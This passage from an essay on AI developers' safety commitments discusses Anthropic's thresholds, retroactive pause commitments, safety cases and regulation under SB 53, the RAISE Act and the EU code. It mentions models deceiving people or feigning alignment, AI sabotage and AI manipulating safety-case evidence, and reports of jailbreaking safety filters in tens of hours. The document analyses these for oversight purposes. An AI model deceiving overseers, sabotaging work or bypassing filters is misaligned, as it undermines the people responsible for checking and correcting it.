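He expected public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards the Roadmap's goals, but agreed with critics that these were a weaker threat than having to stop training models. He hoped that more specific and realistic goals would make up for the difference, but admitted that he couldn't be confident they would.

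The critics and Anthropic's defenders also argued about whether anyone could have foreseen the ambiguity. A commenter under Mowshowitz's article asked for evidence that someone had predicted a long period in which Anthropic could neither rule out that a model had crossed its thresholds nor show that it had. Righetti came close in 2024, when he warned that models might soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. He wrote this after Anthropic's first policy but well before Opus 4, so Anthropic had some warning.

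Developers have less reason to build a test if they face no penalty for lacking one, and they have a reason to avoid finding a positive result if the penalty for it is enormous. A promise would be more workable if a single company could realistically keep it. For example, a developer could promise to treat a missing or unclear test as a positive result wherever effective safeguards are affordable, and to finish the test for the next threshold by a stated date.

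Outsiders could check whether the test was ready on time even if they disagreed about what the model can do. Williams and Freund suggest similar promises, including minimum staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before the release of models above a certain level. A minimum budget for new tests would be a natural addition.

None of this solves the problem of a capability that no affordable safeguard can contain. Anthropic might then have to choose between pausing alone and continuing with a model it considers dangerous. Karnofsky thinks pausing could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them. He has not turned this into a promise because he doubts he can define the circumstances well enough in advance. Habryka urged him to publish the document, which would at least let others compare Anthropic's later decisions with what Karnofsky thought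 beforehand.

### Acting as if the promise were old

A developer without a suitable commitment could ask what it would have promised several years ago, and act on that now. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause as soon as AI systems seemed to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close. Under a retroactive commitment, developers would pause once a model looked potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof that it had fully met the condition. The pause would last until safety researchers agreed on the right precautions and the developers had put them in place.

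Developers often raise their thresholds because an ability that seemed alarming in a forecast can seem ordinary once people have used it for a few months. A retroactive commitment would counteract this by having the developer use the judgement it had before it got used to the model or had a product to sell.

The weakness of relying on a promise nobody made is that supporters of a pause can imagine a condition that models have already met, while opponents can imagine a stricter one. Real promises can also be mistaken. Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold would have required ASL-3 safeguards at a capability level that the company later decided did not need them.

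Predictions that companies published at the time are more useful than promises people imagine they made. For example, Anthropic guessed in 2023 that ASL-4 might apply once AI became the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks. If a later model fit that description, it would be fair to ask Anthropic why the description no longer mattered. The match would not prove that the company had broken a promise, because it had called the description a guess.

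### Arguing from safeguards instead of inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is the inability argument. In early 2025, Painter expected this argument to stop working soon.

Events have largely supported him, first in biology and then in automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that this relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

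Under the policy then in force, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Here the precautionary trigger led to a written argument about risk instead of a set of safeguards.

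Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry use safety arguments instead of fixed lists of controls. Its 2026 policy describes what a developer would have to show at each threshold.

| Threshold | What the developer should argue | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Filters that are hard to jailbreak, quick detection of misuse, protection against opportunistic theft |
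| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The same is true of well-funded and well-staffed groups | Similar measures to a higher standard, including much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether it could commit sabotage unnoticed, evidence that it is not inclined to |
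| Automated research | Neither outsiders, employees nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | All of the above to a higher standard, including limits on the company's own executives |

Karnofsky would like governments to enforce something similar, based loosely on how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Developers could choose their evidence but would have to cover certain topics. This avoids writing detailed rules for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. But it gives developers a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a strong argument, unless an outside body judges it.

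Developers still need good tests to make these arguments. Someone has to try to defeat a filter to show that it works, and a failed attempt may only mean that the testers lacked skill or time. Habryka estimated that anyone could jailbreak the leading models for a particular question in roughly ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections Anthropic had announced did not cover. A member of the team behind that example confirmed the mistake, but added that the team had later bypassed the biology filters with about 40 hours of work. The team reported the method, and it no longer works.

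These are informal comments, but they show why a safety case has to specify the attacker. Forty hours might discourage a curious individual but would hardly matter to a group willing to spend a year making a weapon. An attacker who has to send many suspicious requests is also easier to catch, so a developer that relies on catching attackers this way should test its monitoring as well as its filters.

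Safeguard standards can be as ambiguous as capability thresholds. According to Karnofsky, some Anthropic employees believed that ASL-3 security had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the standard was lower. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover, and it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 later that month.

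Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that the main danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. That reason is plausible, but people may still suspect a company that changes a standard just before it has to meet it, as they would if it changed a test just before its model took it.

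Writing the argument down still helps. Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards and found that collecting the evidence in one place exposed the weakest parts. Later, when colleagues considered loosening a filter or granting an exemption, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Safety cases also become harder to trust as models improve. Anthropic warns that once AI systems reach the threshold for automated research, they may do much of the work behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A developer would then need strong independent evidence that the systems helping to write its safety case were not deceiving it.

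Outside review would help, but Anthropic requires it only when a model meets the threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report omits information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Karnofsky agreed that the requirement should ideally apply earlier, but said that there were few suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic and that the company would have little recourse against an unfair review based on confidential evidence. Anthropic has sought outside reviews before its policy required them, including METR's reviews of its section on automated research.

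### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all cover how developers assess catastrophic risks. As Anthropic notes, they build on companies' voluntary policies by requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing those risks. A company's legal duties therefore still apply if it weakens its own policy, and Anthropic now has a separate document for meeting them.

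California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk as well as published thresholds, according to Williams and Freund. The European code requires a "Safety and Security Report". Both kinds of report cover much of the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. These requirements make it easier for regulators to notice a missing test, but a developer can describe how it intends to assess a threshold before it has a working test.

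The European code comes closest to making ambiguity count against the developer. A commenter under Karnofsky's post quoted a provision that signatories will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory without a good test would still have to reach and justify that conclusion before going ahead. But the developer makes the determination itself, so the provision's effect depends on how much evidence the regulator demands.

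The code requires developers to define a higher tier of risk and forecast when their models will progress beyond the current one, which gives a regulator a threshold and an expected date. Neither these duties nor California's duty to publish thresholds sets a deadline for a working test. A regulator that wanted to guarantee lead time could require the test for the next tier to be ready a fixed number of months before the developer expects to reach that tier.
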